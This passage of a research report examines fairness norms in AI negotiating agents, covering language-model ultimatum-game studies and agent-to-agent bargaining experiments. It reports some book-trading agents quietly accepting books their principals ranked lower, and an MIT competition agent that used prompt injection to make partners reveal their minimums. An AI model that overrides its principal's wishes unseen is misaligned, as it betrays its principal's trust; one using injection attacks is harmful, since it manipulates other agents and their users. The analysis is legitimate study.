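The assumptions are demanding. Both sides must know all the payoffs, be able to read each other's code exactly, and submit their programs independently. When two programs seem equally good, principals must choose the one that is more willing to renegotiate. A company might refuse to reveal its purchasing agent's code because the seller could then see the worst deal the agent would accept.

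The original argument also has a flaw, which Lukas Finnveden pointed out. A program built this way offers its fallback to any partner that can renegotiate, even one that has become more aggressive because of the offer. Such a partner risks little by demanding more. The likely fix is to withdraw the fallback from partners that respond this way, but the researchers had not confirmed that the proof would still work with that change.

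### Whether agents would take part

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but is not certain they will. An early system, or the people in charge of it, might make a commitment that rules out safe improvements. An agent might also refuse to take part because it expects others to demand more once failure is less harmful, as in the server example.

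DiGiovanni discusses two possible safeguards. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the safe improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the partner wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its partner would refuse. The agent meets the first condition but not the second, because it raised its demand in the expectation that failure would do less harm. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

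A company that builds negotiating agents can check whether its agent treats two kinds of partner alike, but it is harder to establish what the agent would have demanded if nobody had invented the safe improvement. The company may also have chosen a stricter agent because it expected failures to do little harm.

Some safe improvements may avoid part of this problem. A principal can give its agent a *surrogate goal*, making it care about something the principal doesn't value, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent has a reason to threaten that instead. If the agent gives in just as often as before, the threatener loses nothing, and carrying out a threat does less harm. DiGiovanni suggests that this change to an agent's goals might be easier to verify than its behaviour in every hypothetical case. But surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining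 commitments.

The agenda also includes plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would prevent safe improvements later. DiGiovanni reports that the models he and his colleagues have tried are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material. Later in 2026, a post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page described another obstacle. An agent may opt out of an improvement that would benefit it in one negotiation to signal that it is aggressive and get better terms in others.

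### Disagreement about procedures

Even agents that want a procedure may disagree about which one to use. Suppose again that A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash. Van Damme's procedure leads to (50, 25). Repeatedly guaranteeing each side the lower of its two payoffs leads to about (52.8, 23.6). A prefers the second procedure and B the first, so they have the same kind of conflict as before.

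Economists haven't agreed on a procedure either. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* finds undesirable properties in both van Damme's procedure and one by Chun. Van Damme's can produce inefficient outcomes, so Naeve-Steinweg (1999) modified it. Naeve-Steinweg (2002) studied procedures that favour the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead of Nash's. Marco Gil, Peris Ferrando and Subiza Martínez (1995) proposed another procedure, with axioms for it, in *A mechanism for meta-bargaining problems*. Agents that disagree about the axioms for a fair split could also disagree about those for a fair procedure.

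Safe improvements raise the same difficulty, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the *SPI selection problem*. If A and B set aside 40 hours in case their agents fail to agree, they could divide the hours equally, which gives payoffs of (20, 10), or equalise the gains, which gives (13.3, 13.3). A prefers the first fallback and B the second, and if neither gives way, they have no fallback.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever safe improvement the other side asks for, provided that it cannot be safely improved further. This applies tolerance to the choice of procedure and makes sense for a player that would otherwise get nothing, but partners that know the player will do this can ask for the version that suits them best. A strict partner may also be hard to avoid at this stage, because a fallback procedure matters only when agents have already refused to compromise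 on the split, and those agents are probably more likely than average to refuse again.

The regress is less serious if each new dispute is over a smaller amount. A and B's original demands of 55.6 and 25 exceeded the available time by 5.6 hours. If they argue about the two procedures, their demands of 52.8 and 25 exceed it by only 2.8. Two strict agents would still get nothing, but A would lose only 2.8 by yielding, instead of 5.6. By the earlier break-even formula, A should be strict about the solution only if flexible partners are more than 18 times as common as partners that insist on Nash, and strict about the procedure only if they are more than 36 times as common as partners that insist on van Damme's.

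## How fairness norms differ between language models, and who sets them

How strict a company's agent should be depends on how many of its partners will refuse to concede, and some of those partners will be other companies' language models. Researchers have begun to measure what individual models offer and accept, mostly in the ultimatum game. Models' offers and acceptances vary so much with the stakes, the language and the side a model represents that many models may have no single fairness norm.

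### What models offer and what they accept

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models as both proposer and responder. The pot ranged from $10 to $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. The researchers repeated each version at least 50 times. These are the averages, as percentages of the pot:

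| Model | Offer | Lowest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |

Like the Yasawans, the larger Llama model makes generous offers but accepts very low ones. GPT-5 mini comes close to the selfish player of standard theory, and its average offer is below the average minimum that every other model in the table will accept. Five of the six models ran on a consumer laptop, so a company could meet stronger agents than these.

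In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of four models with human players, every model except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people do. The GPT model accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated how much the small model Gemma-7B dislikes inequality. In the standard formula they used, an agent that gets *x* while its partner gets *y* values the deal at

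*x* − *α*(*y* − *x*) if it gets less than its partner, and *x* − *β*(*x* − *y*) if it gets more.

*α* measures dislike of being behind, and *β* measures dislike of being ahead. For people, *α* is usually between 0.6 and 1 and *β* between 0.2 and 0.3. The estimates for Gemma-7B reverse this pattern, with *α* at 0.454 and *β* at 0.542. An agent with *β* above 0.5 prefers an equal split even if its partner can't refuse, because each unit it gives its partner narrows the gap between them by two. Consistent with this, Gemma-7B offered nearly half.

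The estimate of *α* is less convincing. A responder should refuse any share below *α*/(1 + 2*α*), which is 24% for Gemma-7B, but Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. The pots held only 2 to 10 units and offers had to be whole numbers, so the smallest positive offer in a pot of 3 was a third. The smaller pots therefore couldn't test whether Gemma-7B would accept a low share. It is probably even more tolerant than its estimated *α* suggests.

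A generous offer can come from a sense of fairness or from fear of refusal. Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse, helps separate the two. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten leading models offered more when the other player could refuse. The other five either ignored the threat of refusal or were already offering enough to avoid it.

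The explanations that models gave Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the generous offers were meant to avoid refusal. Many recommended giving away most of the pot because the responder's minimum was unknown and a refusal would leave both sides with nothing. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. This is a poor way to handle the risk, since nearly any responder would accept $5. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

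### Why cooperation rates do not measure fairness

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers. It reports 51,906 trials in total but lists 54,560 for one of its two sets of experiments, so at least one count is wrong. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game and demanded 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

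In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, a 48-fold difference. This does not show that their fairness norms differ that much, because the game involves no dispute over the split. A model that rarely cooperates is either defecting selfishly or expecting its partner to defect. The ratio is also large partly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero. If it had cooperated 3% of the time, it would have been almost as uncooperative, but the difference would have been 24-fold.

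Models differed much less in what they demanded. When they played each other, their demands mostly fell between 32% and 51% of the pot, and the more cooperative models did not demand less. Two models at the top of that range would together demand 102% of the pot and get nothing, while two at the bottom would leave 36% unclaimed. Most pairs would demand too little rather than too much.

Most models also avoided risk. Twenty of the 25 scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking drawn from four games, two of them versions of chicken and two about sending signals. If the low scores reflect how the models play chicken, a partner that holds out would usually get its way. But the index is only a rough guide to this because it combines both kinds of game.

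The evidence is thinner for the strongest models. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

### One model, several standards

The averages in the table do not show the large differences within each model. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% of a $10 pot when playing for itself. When it advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering 20% or less. DeepSeek advised people to offer another person about half of $10 but an AI only a tenth. When DeepSeek was the AI responding to a person's offer, it required about 27%, so it would have refused the tenth it had advised people to offer.

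The size of the pot also affected some models' offers. Raising it from $10 to $10,000 lowered the smaller Llama model's average offer by about 40 percentage points, raised Gemma's by about 17, and made almost no difference to GPT-5 mini's. Most models gave similar answers each time they received exactly the same question, so the differences come mainly from the situation rather than chance. A company can therefore measure them by testing its agent in the situation where the agent will be used.

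Fairness norms also vary with the language used. In *The Language of Bargaining*, four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic accepted 93.1% of ultimatum proposals in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The difference between Hindi and English was not significant. Rewording the instructions, or writing them in the target language's own script, did not change the overall pattern.

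The study's other games give evidence that the models did not refuse more often in the Indian languages just because they were less competent in them. When the models haggled over a price, they agreed at least as often in each Indian language as in English, and when they traded resources, they agreed at almost the same rate in all four languages. If they were generally less skilled in the Indian languages, they should have failed more often in these games too.

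Higher refusal rates in Punjabi and Gujarati than in English don't establish that the fairness norm changed. In Punjabi, proposers opened with an average offer of 38, compared with 43 in English, so responders may have applied the same standard to worse offers. In Gujarati, the average opening offer was 43, the same as in English, yet responders refused more often. That looks more like a stricter standard, although offers in Gujarati also varied more, so responders probably saw more very low ones. Acceptance rates for each size of offer would help show whether the standard changed.

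The refusals also reduced payoffs less than you would expect from the acceptance rates. The two players' average payoffs add up to about 98 in English and 94 in Gujarati. If the pot was always 100, most refusals must have led to another offer and then a deal.

### How easily a norm can be changed

A principal can try to choose an agent's norm by describing the agent in its instructions, and one word can be enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units in the dictator game. It gave away 46% on average with neutral instructions, 49% when the instructions described it as generous and 22% when they described it as selfish. The word "generous" made little difference because the model was already giving nearly half.

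Newer models can be harder to steer toward greedy offers. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested whether proposers told to be greedy would try to keep at least 70% of the pot. When both players were told to be greedy, GPT-5.2 kept only 47% to 48% on average. It may not have followed the instruction, or it may have predicted that a greedy responder would refuse a lower offer. The result is also uncertain because each condition had only ten simulations.

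A developer, or anyone else with access to a model's internal workings, can change its behaviour without changing the instructions. Zhang and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish instructions.
2. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity down into simpler components called features, to find the features that differed most.
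3. They increased or decreased the activity of those features while the model answered under neutral instructions.

Adjusting the features in the generous direction moved gifts towards an equal split, and adjusting them in the selfish direction moved gifts towards zero. The adjustment also affected games that the researchers had not used to find the features. In a trust game, where one player invests money in the hope that the other will return some of it, the average investment rose from 16% to 43% with the generous adjustment and fell to 3% with the selfish one. Answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment didn't just make the model give larger numbers.

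In the ultimatum game, the adjustment moved the model's offers and its minimum acceptable offers in the same direction. A model that had only become kinder would offer more as a proposer but accept lower offers as a responder. Zhang and colleagues seem to have found something closer to a fairness standard that the model applies in both roles. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have such a standard, but it comes from one small model.

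*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity with giving it instructions. Across four tasks, including the responder's decision in the ultimatum game, internal adjustments often worked better than simple instructions. The advantage shrank when the instructions included worked examples or told the model to reason step by step. A principal that can't change a model's internal activity may therefore still be able to change the model's fairness norm with a carefully written prompt.

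Settings that seem unrelated to fairness may also affect an agent's fairness norms. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason before answering tend to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. If the same holds in bargaining, turning on reasoning could make a responder accept offers it would otherwise have refused. They also found that emotional instructions can have extreme effects. A model told to be mildly afraid never gambled, however good the odds. A negotiating partner can also write emotional messages, so it might be able to shift an agent's fairness standard without access to the agent's instructions.

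### Who sets the norm

Developers probably have the most influence over a model's fairness norms, but nobody has yet traced a norm to a particular part of training. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that very generous offers come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and may make it too polite to bargain. They didn't test this by comparing versions of a model with and without that training. In the 25-model comparison, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. This also suggests that training has an effect, but developers differ in many other ways.

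Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) provides some evidence from a more realistic setting. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and Claude agents traded the books on their behalf. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. But better results may come from greater skill, so this doesn't show that the models had different norms.

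Developers and principals may also want different things. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, agents told to bargain ruthlessly did slightly better in the book experiment. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would get a book. A developer might welcome that behaviour because it makes the whole market work better, but a principal who wanted the best available book might not, and may never find out that the agent gave it up.

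The same report describes an October 2026 Financial Times story on how Anthropic is approaching this problem. Unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking said it had asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while seeking a fair result. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the issue as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. Anthropic is reportedly working on norms for negotiations between models, and considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. The company declined to comment.

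A developer could avoid normative disagreement among its own agents by giving them all the same norm. Its agents could still clash with another developer's, and bargaining partners who knew the norm would know how far these agents would yield. Anthropic has reportedly explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document could state the agent's acceptance set, which would leave the choice of norm to the user.

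Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and US how socially appropriate various choices were. In their first experiment, participants rated eleven ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Some rated a person's decision, and others rated the decision of a language model that a person had delegated the task to. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings show what they thought others considered appropriate.

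People rated the same division as less appropriate when a model made it than when a person did. In the ultimatum game, they thought it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a person's. But they rated a model's refusal as no less appropriate than a person's. An agent that bargains with people may therefore need to offer more than its principal would in person, but it can refuse unfair offers without causing extra offence. These ratings are for dividing a small windfall, and people may expect tougher behaviour from an agent negotiating a contract.

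Four of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested offered more when the responder was human, which is what people seem to want. Gemma offered less, so a company can't assume that its agent will offer humans more.

### Whether a textbook game reveals a real norm

The ultimatum game is famous and appears in language models' training data. The 2024 study *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* tested GPT-4 in several bargaining games, and the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. When the researchers added a third turn, which swapped the players' roles and gave the first player the final decision, GPT-4 did not fully carry over the strategy it had used in the standard game. It may have learned what to do in the standard game without learning the reasons for it.

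Based on the models' explanations, Araujo and Uhlig think that copying published results explains little of their data. The models' behavior also shifted a lot with stakes and opponents, which supports this view, because a model that just repeated the human average would offer around 40% every time. But those shifts are also evidence against a stable norm. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, gave models different personalities in the ultimatum game and concluded that the resulting patterns came from the prompts and did not reflect real motives.

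For someone building an agent, why a model refuses certain offers matters less than whether it will refuse the same offers in a real negotiation, with a long conversation, several issues and a principal's instructions. The 25-model comparison does not answer this, because its planned tests of different cover stories and personalities were not run at scale.

These games can show how far a model will depart from an equal split, but not which rule it would use when equal money, equal gains and the highest total require different outcomes. This is because most of the standard solutions recommend half when both players value the money equally. The two purchasing agents in the manufacturers' example might both offer half in an ultimatum game and still disagree about the discount.

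The server problem would be a better test. A builder could ask a model to negotiate for A and then for B, using the language and instructions it will have in practice. If the model insisted on 50 for A and accepted 25 for B, it would be following the Nash solution in both roles. If it insisted on 50 for A but also on 33.3 for B, it would be choosing whichever norm favoured its principal. The builder would have to repeat the test after every update.

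## What happens when different AI agents negotiate with each other

Testing a model on its own can show which splits it would accept, but not how it will do against a partner that wants something else. If the trade-off between tolerance and strictness holds for language models, tolerant agents should reach more deals than strict ones, but on worse terms. Several experiments in which language-model agents bargain with each other support fairly well the prediction that tolerant agents reach more deals, but the evidence about terms is more limited and easier to misread.

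### Fair and aggressive agents on a shared road

The closest test is *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), in which two agents, both running the small model Gemma 3 12B, divided the space on a road. One represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers. In each round both agents publicly claimed a share, and they reached a deal as soon as the two claims added up to 100% or less. After five rounds without a deal, each side received a share in proportion to its traffic. Each round of delay made the final share worth 10% less.

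The researchers told each agent either to get as much of the road as possible for its own side or to seek a division that was fair to both. In half of the trials they also gave the agents some general facts about traffic and safety. Each figure below is the percentage of 135 trials that ended in a deal:

| Pairing | With traffic facts | Without traffic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9 | 29.6 |
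| Only the human-driver agent fair | 54.8 | 70.4 |
| Only the self-driving agent fair | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| Both fair | 99.3 | 100 |

Making either agent fair raised the deal rate, whatever its partner's instructions were. The same team's *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* reports the same pattern, with 750 deals in 1,080 trials. The deals in the table also add up to 750, so the second paper almost certainly describes the same experiment rather than a replication.

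The instructions in this experiment didn't define fairness, so an agent told to be fair was not necessarily tolerant. The agents could reasonably have divided the road equally, by the amount of traffic, or by the space each car needs to be safe. When the fair agent representing human drivers was given traffic facts, including that human drivers need longer gaps than self-driving cars, it cited safety margins and slow reactions to justify claiming more of the road. Without these facts, its deal rate with an aggressive partner was 16 points higher. A builder who tells an agent to be fair and then tells it about its principal's needs may get a stricter agent than intended.

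The gap between the two mixed pairings may also come partly from the wording of the instructions, since harsher instructions could have produced a harsher agent. The researchers told the aggressive self-driving agent to take as much road as it could "even if this harms" human drivers. In the reverse pairing, they told the aggressive human-driver agent only that its gains might reduce the other side's share.

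Greed seems to explain the failed negotiations between aggressive agents better than a clash of fairness norms does. When both sides had equal traffic, splitting equally and splitting by traffic both gave each side half. These trials should have been the easiest to settle if the agents had been arguing over which rule to follow. But when the agents were given the traffic facts, only one of 15 such trials ended in a deal, compared with 42 of 120 when traffic was unequal.

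### What aggression would have to earn

Zhou and colleagues analyse the division of the road only for deals between two aggressive agents. There, the self-driving side's share of the road was about 5 points above its share of the traffic when it was in the minority and 9 points below when it was in the majority. The typical split was therefore between proportional to traffic and equal, even though neither agent had instructions to be fair.

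A principal would also want to know how much of the road an aggressive agent gets from a fair partner. The deal rates show only how much it would need to do better than a fair agent. Suppose two fair agents each end up with 45% of the road. With the traffic facts, a self-driving agent that turns aggressive against a fair partner reaches a deal 54.8% of the time instead of 99.3%. If failing to reach a deal were worth nothing, the agent would have to average more than 81% of the road in those deals to do better than if it had stayed fair. The human-driver agent loses fewer deals by turning aggressive, so it would need only about 53%.

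Failure did much less harm in the experiment, where the fallback gave each side half the road on average, worth about 33% after the delay. Accounting for this fallback lowers the two thresholds to roughly 55% and 47%. Aggression could easily be worthwhile at those thresholds and still be a bad policy for a company that gets nothing when talks fail.

In the last round, failing to agree didn't reduce the two sides' combined payoff. The fallback divided the whole road, and a last-round deal lost just as much value through delay, so no deal at that point could give one side more than the fallback without giving the other less. Agents had good reasons to settle early, but if they hadn't settled by the fifth round, they had nothing left to gain overall by agreeing.

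### Deals that came at once or not at all

When the agents' opening claims clashed, at least four in five negotiations failed. The 1,080 trials took 4,958 turns in total. The 330 failures each lasted five rounds of two turns, or 3,300 turns altogether, which leaves 1,658 turns for the 750 deals. That is about 2.2 turns per deal, and the minimum is two. At most 79 deals can therefore have come after the first round, compared with 330 failures.

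The opening claims decided most outcomes, and the agents had little success repairing a bad start, which makes the experiment more like the Nash demand game than like haggling. A fair pair could still recover. In one trial, the self-driving agent first claimed 70% while privately aiming for 65%, and its partner claimed 40%. Over three rounds they brought the total down from 110% to 100%.

In another trial, two aggressive agents changed their claims but got no closer to agreement. The self-driving agent, whose side had seven-ninths of the traffic, lowered its claim from 85% to 65%, while the human-driver agent raised its own from 30% to 50%, so the total was 115% in every round. The self-driving agent's last claim would have left the human-driver agent 35% of the road, but the human-driver agent held out for half and got 22% under the fallback. Making concessions to a partner that keeps raising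 its claim therefore doesn't guarantee a deal.

The second road-sharing paper links failure to "conflict escalation", in which one agent dismisses or pressures the other and the other responds by claiming more. This happened in every failed trial but in only 2.7% of deals. The researchers note that failed talks lasted longer, which gave the agents more chances to escalate. This difference in length probably matters a great deal, because an agent can't raise its claim before the second round, and most deals were done by then. At least a quarter of the deals that took longer were reached despite an escalation.

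Tone was a poor guide to whether talks succeeded. When one agent pressed the other to give way, the other most often pressed back, in 43% of cases in successful talks and 42% in failed ones. The difference was larger in how often pressed agents lowered their claims, which they did 52% of the time in successful talks and 24% in failed ones. But the 52% figure rests on few cases, since at most 158 turns in successful talks came after the first round.

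### Agreement that leaves value unclaimed

Two fair agents nearly always reached a deal, but the deal often wasted at least a fifth of the road. Without the traffic facts, they agreed in all 135 trials, but only 56% of their deals used more than 80% of the road. With the facts, 73% did. When two aggressive agents agreed, their deals used 96% of the road on average, and 42 of the 43 used more than 80%.

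The settlement rule caused part of the waste. Each fair agent left some of the total for the other, and the talks ended as soon as their claims were compatible, so neither could ask for what remained. A second stage in which the agents divide the remainder would recover most of what was wasted without making the first deal harder to reach.

Even so, the fair pairs probably did better overall. Counting deals, failures and delay, two aggressive agents with the traffic facts got about 75% of what an undivided road would have been worth if they had settled immediately. Two fair agents did better than this if their deals used more than about 75% of the road on average. If failure had been worth nothing, the aggressive pairs would have got only about 30% of the undivided road's value.

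A high agreement rate is a weak measure of how well an agent negotiates, because it can result from both agents asking for too little. A principal who sees only the number of signed deals can't tell whether this happened.

### Warm and dominant agents

A competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a much more varied population of agents. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other. They bargained over the price of a chair, over a lease and over a job contract. The lease and the contract involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them. Agents could also leave without a deal.

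The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. 凤凰网 puts Vaccaro's total at more than 180,000, so the data have probably grown since.

Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on two traits. *Warmth* meant being friendly and showing sympathy for the other side's needs. *Dominance* meant being assertive, competitive and focused on one's own interests. The researchers then compared these scores with the results:

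| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher | No significant effect |
| Value claimed when there is a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Value claimed in multi-issue talks, counting failures | Higher | No significant effect |

Warmer agents reached more deals but on worse terms, as the trade-off predicts for tolerant agents. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better outcomes. This is true of the lease and job negotiations as a whole, where the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms.

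But the lower value per deal doesn't prove that warm agents gave more away. Suppose a cold agent earns 60 in each of seven easy negotiations, but reaches no deal in three hard ones and earns nothing from them. A warm agent also earns 60 in each easy negotiation, and reaches deals worth 20 in each hard one. The warm agent averages 48 per deal and the cold agent 60, even though the warm agent never did worse in any negotiation and earned 480 in total instead of 420. A fair comparison would average over all negotiations, including the failed ones, and count each failure as whatever the agent gets when there is no deal.

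This problem affects the dominance result less, because dominant agents did not reach significantly fewer deals. They seem to have got better terms from partners that would have agreed anyway. In the multi-issue talks they also created less joint value, so they took a larger share of a smaller total.

Warmth is also different from tolerance. Warm agents thanked their partners more, used more positive language and more often phrased proposals as possibilities. An agent can do all of this and still refuse any offer below its minimum. If warmth raised the deal rate by making offers easier to accept, a principal could combine a warm manner with a strict norm. The researchers found no interaction between warmth and dominance, which suggests that an agent can have some of both without one cancelling the benefits of the other.

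The contest's scoring may also have influenced the results, because prizes depended partly on how satisfied the other side was. This gave competitors a reason to write agents that were more pleasant than a company might want. Under the earlier break-even formula, strict agents should do best when their partners tend to yield. But warm agents did well in the lease and job negotiations, so either many agents there were firmer than one would expect from the scoring, or warm agents succeeded mostly by persuading rather than conceding.

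### When a partner can extract the minimum

The agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition relied on *prompt injection*, an attack that hides commands in a message so that the model reading it follows them. The commands made its partners reveal what they were prepared to offer. Whenever a partner then proposed a worse deal, the agent replied with a question from a popular book on negotiation, "How am I supposed to do that?" Its partners' satisfaction was among the lowest 4% in the competition.

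An attack that extracts an agent's instructions harms a tolerant agent more than a strict one. A partner that learns which deals a tolerant agent will accept can offer the worst of them for that agent every time, while the only useful thing it learns from a strict agent is that the agent will hold to its stated terms. A builder who wants a tolerant agent therefore has to protect its instructions better, or keep the full list of acceptable deals out of the model's reach until an offer arrives.

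The competition's best all-round agent combined preparation with this kind of protection. Before negotiating, it worked out its priorities, its walk-away price and the other side's likely goals, and it kept this analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its partners' satisfaction.

### Stronger and weaker models in one market

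The road-sharing and MIT experiments assigned every agent its partners, but in Anthropic's Project Deal, agents advertised their principals' belongings in a shared channel and could approach any other agent. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the one run where people actually exchanged the goods, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

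In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus made more deals and got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

Principals didn't notice the difference in their agents' results. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A company that judges its agent by whether the deals look fair could therefore keep using one that loses money to better negotiators.

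Some participants had asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sales or prices. This seems to contradict the road-sharing results, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect big enough to matter. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and the published significance level implies a plausible range from about 8 points less likely to 18 points more likely.

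Anthropic's participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive sellers may have differed from the others in what they owned or how much they wanted to sell. Zhou and colleagues assigned the instructions, so their evidence on the effect of aggression is stronger. Both findings could still be correct, because the office sellers, unlike the road-sharing agents, could turn to another partner.

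A norm that both sides accept can still favour whoever makes the more extreme opening offer, as one sale in the office market shows. A seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65 after the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference. If the seller's agent had opened at $95 and the buyer's agent had still offered $55, splitting the difference would have given a price of $75. This norm can therefore look balanced without dividing the gain from the sale equally. If the buyer always agrees to meet in the middle, each extra dollar in the seller's opening price raises the final price by 50 cents.

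### Telling skill from fairness norms

Looking at both the number of deals an agent closes and the terms it gets helps to separate skill from norms. A change of norm should improve one at the expense of the other, while greater skill can improve both. Opus closed more deals than Haiku and got better prices, so greater skill is the most likely explanation of its advantage. If Haiku had got worse prices only because it was more willing to compromise, it should have closed more deals than Opus.

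An agent might also improve on both counts without being more skilful, because its norm happens to match its partners' norms. That is unlikely to explain the results in Anthropic's mixed runs. Each participant had an even chance of getting either model, so both models met Opus about as often as they met Haiku. Overpaying might have left Haiku with less money for later purchases, but this probably mattered little, since participants spent less than $60 of their $100 on average.

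By the same test, the best all-round agent in the MIT competition succeeded mostly through skill. It used the same model as its rivals, so instructions alone can make a large difference to skill. The results for warmth look more like the effects of a norm, and the results for dominance fall somewhere between skill and a norm.

A third factor is how well an agent knows what its principal wants. In Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, each of Anthropic's agents learned about its principal's taste from a chat of about five minutes. The agents then ranked pairs of books in the same order as their principals 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information, and less because of how they traded.

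Strictness is less valuable when an agent has poor information. An agent that holds out for the book it thinks is better is wrong 39% of the time. If the better book is worth one point more than the worse one, insisting gains only 0.22 points on average (0.61 minus 0.39), while ending up with no book is just as bad as it would be with better information. An agent with information this poor should usually compromise, or ask its principal before refusing. Still, the agents with tough instructions did slightly better in the experiment, so some firmness was useful even with imperfect information.

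Rankings of models don't separate these causes. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a comparison of five leading models, intended to establish which does best when two agents bargain and why. The announcement doesn't name the models or the winner. Such a ranking can help a company choose a model. To help it choose a norm as well, the ranking would have to give separate figures for how many deals each model closed and how good the terms were, because a model could win by closing many poor deals or a few excellent ones.

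### Why adaptation matters

None of these experiments changed the acceptance rule while keeping everything else the same. Zhou and colleagues changed the agents' objectives and let each model decide what to accept. The MIT competitors could write any minimum into their instructions, but the researchers sorted those instructions by warmth and dominance. Participants in Project Deal stated minimum prices, but these were the same in all four runs. So far, only Stastny and colleagues have tested the acceptance rule directly, by varying the set of norms that trained agents accepted in games without language.

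The models' separate results allow a rough estimate of what such a test might find. If each of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested in the ultimatum game always made its average offer and rejected anything below its average minimum, every model would reach a deal with a copy of itself. But 10 of the 30 pairings in which one model makes an offer to a different one would fail, and a developer that tested each model only in self-play would miss these failures.

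The calculation also shows that a responder's earnings depend heavily on whether its partners adapt. Mistral is the strictest responder of the six and GPT-5 mini the most tolerant. If the other five models keep making their usual offers, GPT-5 mini accepts them all and averages 46% of the pot, while Mistral refuses four of the five and averages 14%. If the others instead learn each responder's minimum and offer exactly that, Mistral gets 47% and GPT-5 mini gets almost nothing, though both use the same acceptance rules as before. Real models vary their behaviour with the stakes and the opponent, so the exact numbers mean little, but an experiment with partners that never adapt would overstate the benefit of tolerance.

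### An experiment that would test the trade-off

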